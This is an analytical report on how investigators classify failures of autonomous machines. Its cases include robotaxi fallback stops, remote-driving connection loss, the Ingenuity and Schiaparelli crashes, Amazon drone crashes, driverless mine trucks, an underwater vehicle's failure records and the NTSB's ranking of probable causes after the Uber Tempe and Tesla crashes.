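Waymo says the car had slowed from 17 to 6 mph by the time it hit her, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). At 6 mph a car has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 17 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account does not confirm the lower speed.

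Both official inquiries are at an early stage. The NTSB's account, released on 3 March, gives no probable cause. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26001, on 28 January to examine whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, whether it kept to the speed limits, and how it responded after the impact. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended 40 feet before it. At 17 mph a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, so investigators will need to know where the Waymo accelerated.

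After the impact, the car stopped, a human assessed the scene, and then the car moved, which is the order Koopman wanted from Cruise. But the girl had walked away, so this case does not show that Waymo's software would have recognised a person trapped underneath.

An accident in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025 shows the opposite danger. A teenager opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph and got out. The car braked hard but ran over his right foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency crews lifted the car off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a crash because of what happened to Cruise, but offers no direct evidence. Staying still is a sensible default when nobody knows where the injured person is, but the car needs a way to move a few inches under human guidance once someone knows that a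 wheel is on a foot.

Regulations give little guidance on that decision. European Union rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, or an operator, confirm that the cause is gone. A 2024 international standard, ISO 23793-1, always requires human involvement before the vehicle resumes. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules on how to carry out the move, or on what to do if the cause remains. They expect operators to make mistakes, because operators who have had little to do may face an unfamiliar emergency with incomplete data, perhaps while responsible for several vehicles.

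Even the ISO rule might not have kept the Cruise car from moving again. The rule applies once a vehicle has reached its minimal risk condition, and Cruise's software treated the first stop as a step towards that condition. A rule that applied to every stop after a collision would cover this case.

### When the stop is the hazard

On a rainy Saturday morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Over the next 2 minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles drove around it. Then a Honda SUV coming off the ramp tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in it reported back pain.

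No vehicle hit the Waymo, so a crash count limited to vehicles that made contact would miss its part in the accident. The failure began with the route, but the fallback made the car a stationary obstacle where drivers were merging at speed. The car may have been mechanically able to continue to the next exit. Kröger and Brettin describe research on restricted operational design domains, in which a vehicle may keep driving within tighter limits. To use this approach on US 101, Waymo would have had to establish beforehand that driving slowly to the exit was safer than stopping.

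Understanding AI also relays a passenger's account of a Waymo in Miami that reached the edge of its permitted area in March 2026 and blocked a highway ramp for 45 minutes. Such cases are rare. The same article reviewed 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos over seven months, in which the fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, often at a stop sign or red light. The few mistakes attributable to Waymo mostly involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. The review relied largely on Waymo's own crash reports, so it cannot settle every question of fault.

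Stopped cars can also harm people by delaying help, and a delay to an ambulance would not appear in crash data. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) collects reports of automated vehicles that obstructed emergency crews, or that stopped in lanes and on ramps because of bad weather. It recommends that the vehicles choose stopping places where they won't block lanes or ramps.

### Many cars stopping at once

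A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused this problem across much of a fleet. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote assistance for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and in some cases the late replies added to the congestion. Waymo had no reason to exaggerate the role of remote-assistance demand, so this explanation is well supported.

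Staffing that is ample on a normal day can quickly fall behind when one event affects every car. In an invented example, 70 agents who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the newest request will take more than four minutes to reach an agent.

Lost connections may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disabled cellular networks. For each stalled car, an investigator would need the connection log to determine whether remote staff responded slowly or the car lost its connection, because extra staff would fix only slow responses.

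Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful because each car may have done what its designers intended. But the designers had made the cars ask for confirmation at dark signals, so the software contributed to the demand. Waymo later directed the fleet to pull over and brought cars back to depots in waves. According to Smart Cities Dive, it then began an update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts.

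Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Smith, writing for the law and technology centre Stanford CIS, notes that clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff deal with each car separately.

### Losing the connection during remote driving

Unlike a car that only receives remote advice, a remotely driven car may have no onboard system that can take over if the connection fails. Many designs therefore make the car brake to a stop immediately.

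Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, tested what this would mean for a driver close behind. They took about 186,000 starting situations from drone recordings of a straight city street, each with one vehicle following another. In the simulation, the lead vehicle lost its connection and braked. The following driver reacted after a fixed delay and could brake at up to 3.41 m/s², about a third of g. The ranges below come from two models of how that driver would respond:

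| Following driver's reaction time | Collisions if the lead vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions at about half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These collision rates are not forecasts of crash rates, because many of the starting situations are successive moments from the same drive, and the simulation does not include how often connections fail or how often someone is following closely. Drivers who brake harder than the model allows would avoid some of the collisions, but when Brettin and colleagues let both vehicles brake at 6.5 m/s², the collision rate at a one-second reaction time was still about 10%.

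Gentler braking shifts some of the risk from behind the vehicle to in front of it. From 50 km/h, a vehicle needs about 28 metres to stop at the higher braking rate and 56 metres at the lower one, and nobody is steering or watching for pedestrians while it stops. Researchers in Munich have proposed a "free corridor", a projected stopping path that the remote driver must always keep clear. The corridor protects people ahead if they do not step into it, but a short corridor requires hard braking, which increases the risk from behind again.

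Lower speed reduces both risks. At Tesla's 10 mph cap for remote driving, a car braking at 3.41 m/s² stops in about 3 metres. German rules for remotely driven vehicles require a system for a minimal risk manoeuvre but do not specify what it must be able to do. Investigators therefore have to judge the developer's choice of braking rate and speed themselves.

### Classifying a fallback failure

Investigators can separate the possible failures by asking four questions in order:

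| Question | Failure if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the fallback start when it was needed? | Not triggered | Possibly the Waymos that slowed and then drove into floodwater |
| If the software's information had been true, would the manoeuvre have been suitable? | Wrong manoeuvre | Scottsdale, if the car or remote staff knew that it was on the teenager's foot |
| Was the information true? | Right manoeuvre on wrong information | Cruise, which pulled over as if after a side impact |
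| Did the manoeuvre protect people outside the vehicle? | Safe for the vehicle but not for others | US 101 |

An investigator should continue after the first "no", because a crash can involve more than one of these failures. Cruise's pull-over rule was reasonable for a minor side impact, so the fault found at the third question is the wrong information about the pedestrian's position and the map. Better collision detection and a corrected map would fix that. But no system will always know what it has hit, and Cruise's rule let the car move within a twentieth of a second on unchecked information. The choice of manoeuvre was therefore also at fault, which calls for a rule that keeps the car still until its sensors or a human have established where the person is.

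## Applying the classes to other machines

The four classes come from road vehicles, which can usually stop when something goes wrong. A helicopter in flight cannot, and on Mars nobody can take over the controls either. Driverless mine trucks can stop, but nobody watches any one of them continuously, so the mine relies on controlling who and what may enter their path. The investigations also differ. Space agencies examine their own missions, and a mine inspectorate may publish a two-page report that does not name the mine.

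### A helicopter over bare sand

NASA's helicopter Ingenuity crashed on Mars on 18 January 2024, at the end of its 72nd flight. It navigated with a downward-facing camera. NASA JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) explains that the software tracked the relative motion of rocks, boulders and ridges to calculate the helicopter's position, velocity and orientation. Engineers had designed this system for up to five test flights over flat, pebbly ground. By January 2024 Ingenuity had reached a region of steep sand ripples with few features.

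Ingenuity's navigation trouble developed over three flights. According to SpaceNews's coverage of the engineers' briefing in December 2024, navigation was "starting to struggle" on Flight 70 and triggered an emergency landing on Flight 71. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times what its designers had allowed for, but showed no sign of damage. Controllers planned Flight 72 as a short vertical hop to find out where the helicopter was. It climbed to 12 metres, hovered, took pictures and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system could not find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

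NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the official conclusion that inaccurate navigation data probably started the chain of events. In the most likely scenario, Ingenuity hit the slope of a ripple while moving sideways at high speed, then pitched and rolled so quickly that its spinning blades bent beyond their limits and snapped.

Engineers first suspected that the blades struck the sand, but changed their minds because all four broke about a third of the way from the tip, which suggests that each carried a similar load. They still cannot rule out fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71, in which case the blades may have broken just before touchdown. The navigation finding is firmer, because data sent during the flight recorded the loss of features. Outsiders can do little to check either conclusion, since the Jet Propulsion Laboratory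 (JPL) built Ingenuity and investigated the accident with AeroVironment, which had helped design it.

This was a perception failure outside the conditions the system was designed for, if perception includes the machine's estimate of its own motion. The camera worked, but its images contained too little information. An earlier anomaly had a different cause. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) reports that on the sixth flight the system lost a camera frame and the helicopter tilted back and forth. Software that tolerates a missing frame would fix that problem, but it would not help over bare sand, where the helicopter needs another way to measure its speed.

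Nobody on Earth could have intervened, because a radio signal takes about nine minutes each way at 100 million miles, a round figure the engineers used. The last human decision was to fly again after the emergency landing. That is hard to call a wrong authorisation, because the helicopter had not stopped itself from flying and had to take off among the ripples to leave them.

### A lander that calculated it was underground

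The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander on 19 October 2016 through a larger error of the same kind. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) sets out the inquiry board's findings. The software calculated the lander's attitude by adding up measurements from a rotation sensor, then combined it with the distance measured by a radar to calculate altitude.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
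| 14:45:23 | Parachute release begins. The lander swings so fast that the rotation sensor exceeds its range and raises a "saturation" flag |
| 14:46:03 | Front heat shield drops away on a timer |
| 14:46:19 | Radar switches on and measures distance correctly |
| 14:46:46 | Radar and attitude have disagreed for more than 5 seconds. The software uses the radar data anyway |
| 14:46:49 | Parachute and rear shell separate |
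| 14:46:51 | Braking thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | Thrusters stop at an altitude of about 3.7 km |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |

While the flag was set, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, when it was swinging back and forth. The error grew the longer the flag lasted. At an illustrative rate of 150 degrees per second, a 15-millisecond flag would add about 2 degrees of error, and a 1.1-second flag would add 165. The actual error was about 165 degrees, equivalent to the lander hanging almost upside down.

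The software multiplied the radar distance by the cosine of the tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so in a simplified calculation, a distance of 3.7 km to the ground became an altitude of −3.6 km. The software then compared the lander's total energy with a threshold to decide when to stop the thrusters. At −3.6 km in Martian gravity, the negative potential energy outweighs the kinetic energy at any speed below about 160 metres per second. The software therefore stopped the thrusters as soon as its control logic allowed, after 3 seconds.

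The board named four root causes:

- Engineers had modelled the parachute too optimistically. NASA's more detailed simulations often produced rotation beyond the sensor's range, and ESA's project had itself seen rates above 150 degrees per second in one simulated descent.
- The saturation flag lasted too long, and the software handled it badly.
- The designers had not analysed failures thoroughly enough or made the system robust to them.
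- The project had managed its subcontractors poorly when accepting the hardware. The team believed that the flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured it.

The board thought a 15-millisecond flag would probably have led to a successful landing, and that in that case the other three causes would probably never have been discovered.

The false attitude makes this a perception failure, but it was also a fallback failure, because the software detected a contradiction and handled it badly. The designers had considered only faults in the radar. Because landing without the radar was impossible, their rule brought the radar data in after 5 seconds without checking the attitude. Stopping the thrusters would have been right for a lander on the ground, just as Cruise's pull-over might have been right after a minor side impact.

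Simple checks could have exposed the error. The board recommended that software reject a negative altitude, or a drop from 3.7 km to below zero within one second. The radar was also receiving echoes from the ground, which it could not have done if the lander had been upside down. The board believed that the radar might have supplied enough information about attitude for a soft landing.

ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* describes the inquiry as independent and external, but ESA's Inspector General chaired it, and several members were current or retired ESA staff, alongside university professors and a NASA engineer. The findings are still credible because they place responsibility on ESA's project and its contractors rather than on the Martian wind.

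### Delivery drones that shut down in flight

False altitude readings also brought down two Amazon delivery drones at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, one MK30 drone cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet, and a second did the same at 183 feet four minutes later. Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from 217 feet reaches the ground in less than four seconds, so a remote operator could have done almost nothing.

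The NTSB's probable cause for one of the crashes, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power in flight. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* cites a Bloomberg report that the drones' software registered them as landed because of faulty lidar readings, made worse by rain.

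The part about rain is doubtful. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB found in its final report that there was no rain in the area that day. The NTSB named the software update in its probable cause, which does not depend on whether it rained.

Bloomberg also reported that Amazon had left out a backup, the "squat switches" used on the older MK27 drone. Futurism describes these as metal prongs that pressed in when the drone touched the ground. A source told Bloomberg that the MK27's software had originally confirmed a landing only when two of its three sensors agreed. Amazon disputed Bloomberg's account. If the source is right, the older rule might have kept the propellers turning, because the switches would not have been pressed in mid-air and would have contradicted the lidar.

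This was also a perception failure. The drones carried out an ordinary shutdown, which is harmless after landing but destroys the aircraft at 200 feet. Designers therefore need to require stronger evidence before a flying machine shuts down than before a car stops, because a car that stops on a false alarm only risks being hit from behind.

### A crane that arrived after the survey

Two more MK30s crashed on 1 October 2025 in Tolleson, Arizona, this time during commercial service. They hit the same mobile crane nine minutes apart. Nobody was injured. The NTSB's factual text, which NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) copies from the agency's records, and the data on the first drone in Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* give this sequence:

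| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the surrounding area from rooftops and find no obstructions |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | A crew erects the crane, about 1.25 miles from the drones' base |
| 09:47 | The first drone leaves |
| 09:49 | It hits the crane, whose operator stops work |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves |
| 09:58 | It hits the stationary crane |

Amazon normally scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so the crane stood unnoticed for about two hours. The crane operator estimated that it reached 197 feet, which would have left almost no room below the planned route at about 200 feet. The operator put the impacts at 150 to 165 feet, but flight data show both drones at about 200 feet shortly beforehand. The NTSB has not explained the difference.

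The NTSB had not issued a probable cause by August 2026, so any classification is provisional. An Amazon spokesperson, quoted by DroneDJ, said that the company's review found no problem with the drones or their technology, and that it had added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. That explanation places the failure in the survey. Perception also failed if Amazon relied on the drones' sensors to avoid the crane, but the NTSB has not reported whether it did, or whether the sensors registered the crane.

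The second drone left 7 minutes and 22 seconds after the first drone's data stopped. Even if nobody at Amazon knew about the crane, the loss of a drone was a reason to keep others off the route until someone had found the cause. According to FLYING, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes seem to indicate a systemic problem. That is plausible, because the first crash could have been bad luck, but the second drone left when evidence of the obstacle was already available. This would be a failure of monitoring, though of a different sort from the drivers' in the Ford crashes, because the person or program responsible had to watch the fleet for signs of trouble and didn't need to see what was in front of each drone.

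### Permission to enter instead of supervision

Amazon's survey worked as a form of permission. Somebody checked the area in the morning, and the drones then flew through it without anyone watching the path ahead. Mines with driverless trucks also rely on this kind of permission, but must keep it up to date as people and machines move around.

In a mine with autonomous trucks, a control system stores a map of the roads and assigns a path to each truck. Crewed vehicles carry equipment that reports their positions, and the system keeps trucks out of a protected zone around each one, which miners call a safety bubble. A display in the vehicle can show the driver a truck's planned path. People may enter the area only under set procedures. Nobody has to supervise each truck, but the system can protect only vehicles whose positions it has, and a driver who is unaware of a truck's movements can't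 avoid them.

*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a collision that happened when those two kinds of knowledge did not match. One night, a control room operator at an open-pit mine directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to line up with an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. A crewed water cart was approaching from the opposite direction. Its driver realised too late that the truck was about to turn, tried to get out of the way and suffered minor injuries in the collision.

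The regulator listed three direct causes:

- The paths of the two vehicles crossed.
- The mine had released the loop for use in the control system without marking the intersection or telling people about its intended use.
- The truck detected the water cart in its path, but at about 40 km/h it could not respond in time. At that speed it covered 11 metres every second.

Inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads were a contributory cause. So was the water cart driver's incomplete awareness of the truck's path, even though the cart had a display for monitoring it.

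Authorisation fits this case better than monitoring, because a human had allowed a movement that people on the ground had no reason to expect. The last point, read narrowly, would make it a monitoring failure, but the driver's main job was to drive the water cart, and a screen in the cab does not make someone the supervisor of an oncoming truck. The definition of authorisation used for cars is too narrow for this case. A stopped robotaxi requests a person's permission to proceed, whereas the truck had neither waited nor requested permission. In a mine, permission applies to a road or an area before any particular machine arrives.

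People can also break the entry rules. In WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 214* (2015), supervisors in a light vehicle watched an empty haul truck leave a single-lane controlled area and assumed they could enter. They did not follow the entry process, and on their way out they collided with a loaded truck. The loaded truck had a driver, so the weakness lies in the entry rule and does not depend on automation, but it persists in automated mines. Government of British Columbia (2026) lists a contractor under escort in an autonomous haulage zone who lacked "the appropriate levels of control", though its one-sentence description mentions no collision.

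One answer is to give the people inside the area a way to stop the machines. After a collision involving a semi-autonomous dozer at the Wilpinjong mine in New South Wales, the owner fitted crewed excavators with a proximity system that first sounds an alarm and then stops the dozer, according to Mining Monthly. The owner also gave excavator operators a control that stops all the semi-autonomous dozers. This restores some human supervision and gives it to the people most at risk in a collision.

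Factories commonly protect workers from industrial robots with a fence, and opening its gate should stop the robot. After an injury inside the fence, an investigator would ask how the person got in, whether the gate stopped the robot, and who or what restarted it. It matters much less whether anyone was watching the robot, because an arm at full speed may leave no time to react.

### Stopped trucks that started again

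WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a near miss in which the weak point was the condition for restarting a mine's driverless trucks. A trailer that provided wireless coverage for the trucks failed. Two trucks stopped, and the mine sent two operators to recover them manually. Staff believed that every truck in the area had lost its connection and could not resume driving by itself, so they gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles there.

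The belief was wrong because the two trucks still had their connection. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the system was holding the trucks outside those vehicles' safety bubbles. When staff deactivated the last disconnected vehicle, its bubble disappeared. Both trucks resumed their last command, sounded two blasts of the horn and drove forward while the operators were moving to board. One operator climbed into the cab and took control, and the other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

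The stop worked as designed, and the failure came when it ended, as in Cruise's 2023 crash, where the car moved again with a pedestrian underneath. The trucks were in "exception" mode, which ends automatically when the obstruction clears. The operators should have approached them only when they were in "suspended" mode. Lights on each truck showed its mode, but the operators did not look at them.

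This incident could fall under all four classes. The trucks did not detect a person about to board, the operators missed the lights, a colleague unknowingly released the trucks, and the fallback ended too easily. WorkSafe WA lists all of these as causes, along with the network's limited backup, staff's ability to override critical safety functions, and earlier communication problems that may have made people less wary.

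The release deserves the most weight. Staff gave the trucks permission to move by switching off something else, and nobody had to confirm that the ground around the trucks was clear. Better training about modes and lights would help only as long as people remember it. Requiring a direct command to restart a truck once someone has set out to recover it would protect operators who misunderstand the mode, but it would interrupt hauling for longer.

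### The Sentry record of ordinary faults

Investigators choose accidents for their severity, so their reports cannot show how often machines fail without serious harm. The record of Sentry, an underwater vehicle operated by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI), can show this. Sentry usually works alone for 12 to 24 hours per dive. "We put it in the water, and we let it go," the WHOI engineer Christopher Thierauf told Zaccaria (2024).

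Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, built a taxonomy of failures from the reports that Sentry's operators write after each dive. It describes every failure along three dimensions:

| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Cause | Hardware, software, environment or human error |
| Condition | Constant or intermittent; the state of the vehicle or sea it was linked to; whether it came before, during or after that state; whether the state caused it or only coincided |
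| Effect | Abortive (the mission ended), deviative (the vehicle did something unplanned) or degradative (no visible change yet, but wear or wasted energy) |

The dives, numbered 300 to 750, covered about 5,400 hours. Thierauf and Scheutz used a script to extract the narrative part of each report and two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, to answer a fixed set of questions about it. The models' answers matched fully on 264 of 387 categorisations (68%), and Thierauf and Scheutz settled the other 123 by hand. They counted any departure from the plan as a failure event, even if the dive reached its goals after a correction.

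| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No issues | 253 | 56.9% |
| Deviation, but the mission was completed | 168 | 37.8% |
| Aborted | 24 | 5.4% |

For every aborted dive, Sentry completed seven that did not go to plan. An accident file would leave out almost all of those seven, along with the evidence of how the vehicle or its operators recovered. The record also includes exposure data, which are missing for Tesla's remote driving and Waymo's school bus cases. Dividing the hours by the counts gives one aborted dive about every 225 hours and one dive with any failure about every 28 hours.

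A harmless fault can show operators where to limit a vehicle's use, as it did on Sentry's Dive 510. Scientists had attached a methane sensor to the outside of the vehicle, and its uneven drag caused control problems above 0.6 metres per second. Sentry wandered from its planned lines but finished the survey, and the operators limited the next dives to that speed. Ingenuity's Flights 70 and 71 provided similar warnings, which a list of accidents alone would leave out.

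The causes are less certain than the outcomes. Thierauf and Scheutz report that no single type of cause accounts for a majority of failures, but they give no counts by cause, so readers cannot check this. The two models may also have made the same mistake where they agreed, since both read the same short narrative. Thierauf and Scheutz accept that dive reports can seldom establish cause and effect, because this usually requires access to the vehicle during the fault.

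The 95% success rate applies only to dives that took place, and dives that never start leave no dive report to classify. UNOLS (2026), the body that coordinates US research vessels, reports that on one 2025 cruise only five of Sentry's twelve planned dives succeeded. The team lost three days to weather and two to a shipping delay. It also lost one dive to a sonar failure, and the motors that move the fins failed on three.

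*Failure Rates and Failure Reduction Efforts* (2018) tabulated failures from more than 400 dives by the underwater vehicle Sentry between 2009 and 2016. Thierauf and Scheutz overlook this earlier work when they suggest that their dataset of failures on the same vehicle may be the only one of its kind. Such records are still unusual. *Reliability of two REMUS-100 AUVs* (2009) notes that operators of commercial underwater vehicles had published few detailed fault histories. Mining has at least one large dataset. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (2022) analysed 998 incidents with driverless and manual trucks at a single Western Australian mine.

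### What the classes need outside the road

All four classes remain usable, but only perception carries over with little change.

| Class | Change needed | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Include the machine's estimate of its own position, speed and attitude | Ingenuity, Schiaparelli, the Oregon drones |
| Monitoring | Look for checks before launch, between missions and across a fleet | The second drone in Tolleson |
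| Authorisation | Include the release of roads and areas, entry by people, and releases that nobody intended | The water cart, the restarted trucks |
| Fallback | Where the machine cannot stop, judge whether it had a degraded way to carry on or land | Schiaparelli |

The monitoring class changes most when no human can intervene in time. Schiaparelli took about five minutes to descend from the top of the atmosphere to impact, so looking for an inattentive controller would have been pointless. The mission team's last useful chance to intervene was during sensor testing before launch. An investigator should record this kind of failure as one of verification and name the missing test.

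Fallback also depends on the machine. A car reaches its minimal risk condition by stopping, but a lander in mid-descent can reach a stable state only by landing. Schiaparelli's electronics were not designed to tolerate a failure. The board did not accept this as an excuse for having no way to recover, because the lander had partly redundant data that could have supported a rougher landing.

Many failures fit none of the classes. In January 2018, lightning struck a driverless truck and made a tyre explode (WorkSafe WA, *Significant Incident Report No. 260*, 2018). In one week in 2026, two loaded trucks slid in separate incidents, one of them into the oncoming lane (Government of British Columbia, *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents*, 2026). Seawater flooded Sentry and sparked a fire (WHOI, *A Robot Is Resurrected at Sea*). Such failures may be the norm for underwater vehicles. *On the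 Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (Griffiths, Millard and colleagues, 2001) found that failures of the British vehicle Autosub rarely involved its autonomy and were typical of any complex electromechanical equipment at sea. That evidence is 25 years old, but the fin motor failures in 2025 were of the same kind.

Investigators therefore need a separate entry for the initiating event when it is a power, mechanical or communication fault, or the weather. The four classes can then describe how the machine and its people responded. For the two trucks in Western Australia, the initiating event was a failed communications trailer, and the failure that endangered the operators was the unintended release. Repairing only the trailer would make another stop less likely, but approaching a stopped truck would be just as dangerous. For the lightning strike, the initiating event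 is the whole explanation, so an investigator should leave the four classes blank.

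## Deciding the probable cause

When several failures led to an accident, investigators must decide which to call the cause. In its statement, the NTSB ranks some as the probable cause or contributing factors, while other problems appear only in the findings or a list of safety issues. Readers often take this ranking as a ranking of blame, although the Board does not assign blame.

### From findings to a ranked statement

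In the Tempe investigation, NTSB staff first ruled out factors such as the car's mechanical condition, then examined whether each remaining factor had made a difference. They calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Elaine Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash. On 19 November 2019 the Board adopted 19 findings. Eleven concern Uber's design, supervision or safety management, three concern government oversight and two concern the operator's conduct, but the probable cause mentions only the operator.

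The wording of a finding shows how much causal weight the Board gives it. The Board found that Uber's failure to control the risk of complacency "contributed to the crash", but only that the rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable "increased the safety risks" of testing. Neither this rule nor the software's wrong predictions appear in the ranked statement of probable cause, unless "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures" covers them. That omission is hard to justify on the Board's own evidence, because it also concluded that some of Uber's later software changes could have directly affected the outcome.

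The Board has no published formula for the ranking. In each of the four statements compared below, the probable cause begins with what a human on the road did or failed to do.

### The wording from 2017 to 2026

The oldest of the four comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), on the Tesla that hit a crossing lorry in Williston, Florida.

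| Crash (year of report) | Probable cause | Contributing factors | Safety issues and findings left unranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston (2017) | The lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance | The automation's design, which permitted long disengagement and use against Tesla's guidance | Missing crash and mileage data, communication between vehicles |
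| Tempe (2019) | The operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, because of her phone | Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency, all due to its safety culture; then the impaired pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight | Wrong predictions, braking rules, loss of Volvo's emergency braking, lack of federal assessment |
| San Antonio (2026) | The driver's failure to respond, due to distraction stemming from overreliance | The system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car; that car's position | Weak driver monitoring, lack of data and federal guidelines |
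| Philadelphia (2026) | The driver's failure to respond, due to alcohol and distraction stemming from overreliance and misuse | Speeding; Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise | The same as in San Antonio, plus the limits of emergency braking |

The Williston statement ranks two people's failures equally as the top causes. It places the design one step further from the crash, as a contributor to the driver's overreliance. Robert Sumwalt, then the Board's chairman, put human error and the design closer together, describing the "combined effects of human error and the lack of sufficient system safeguards", as quoted in ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*.

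The Board has also changed how it treats the limits of emergency braking. In 2017 it put the Tesla's collision warning and emergency braking under the heading "Factors Not Affecting the Crash", apparently because Tesla had not designed them to identify crossing lorries. In 2026 NTSB investigators concluded that the San Antonio crash was probably beyond what the Ford's systems could handle, but the Board still listed their failure as a contributing factor. The later approach is more useful, because a known limit can help cause a crash even when the equipment performs as designed.

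The Board did not apply this approach to the Philadelphia crash, where the same model of car also failed to brake for a stopped vehicle. It may have given speed priority because it found that emergency braking would have been more likely to help at the 45 mph limit. That explains why it included speed, but not why it left out the failure to detect the Hyundai Elantra. The evidence of that failure is stronger than in San Antonio, where the car's module recorded nothing.

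The Board also acknowledges that requiring Ford's speed control during BlueCruise would have helped only if the tolerance above the speed limit had been smaller than the 20 mph a driver could choose.

The Board again attributed the collision primarily to a human in the 2017 Las Vegas shuttle case. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, the probable cause was that a lorry driver reversed into an alley and expected the shuttle to stop far enough away. The contributing factor was that the shuttle's attendant was not in a position to take manual control. The Board mentioned the shuttle's own behaviour only in describing what the lorry driver expected.

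### Uber's risk assessment and supervision

Uber's test division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations held the safety manager's duties but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB said the division's list of core values described its philosophy but did not assign anyone responsibility for risk.

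Uber's handling of jaywalking illustrates this. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained operators for this on a closed course with motorised dummies. Yet its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. One part of the company trained operators for a hazard that another part had left out of the design, and nobody was responsible for comparing the two.

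Supervision had similar gaps. Uber had 16 supervisors for 254 operators in Tempe. It banned phone use at the wheel, and the penalty was dismissal. Supervisors could check compliance on cabin video, but usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had used phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

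Infrequent checks had found those 18 cases, which should have warned Uber that the ban was not working. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator involved in the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. On the night of the crash, her phone streamed a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of the time looking down towards it. Video of that trip would have shown a reviewer the problem, but nobody knows whether earlier video would have.

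Until autumn 2017, Uber had two operators in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made logging simpler, Uber removed the second operator and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The Board found that this increased the driver's workload.

### Evidence for a poor safety culture

The Board defines safety culture as the values, attitudes and competencies behind an organisation's approach to safety. It assessed Uber's against the four parts of a safety management system, a framework from aviation:

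- Safety policy sets out methods and responsibilities. Uber had no corporate safety plan.
- Risk management decides which protections are needed. Uber had too few to cover the known limits of its software.
- Safety assurance tests whether the protections work. Uber rarely reviewed the cabin video.
- Safety promotion covers training and communication. Operators did not individually sign the phone policy, which was part of a larger booklet.

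The Board's other example was drug testing. Uber's policy required tests before employment, at random and after a crash, but the operator never took one. Her supervisor arrived soon after the crash and did not ask for a test. This is good evidence that Uber did not enforce its rules, but the lack of testing did not contribute to the crash, because the Board ruled out impairment. The Board relied on a police expert's examination at the scene, since nobody took a blood sample.

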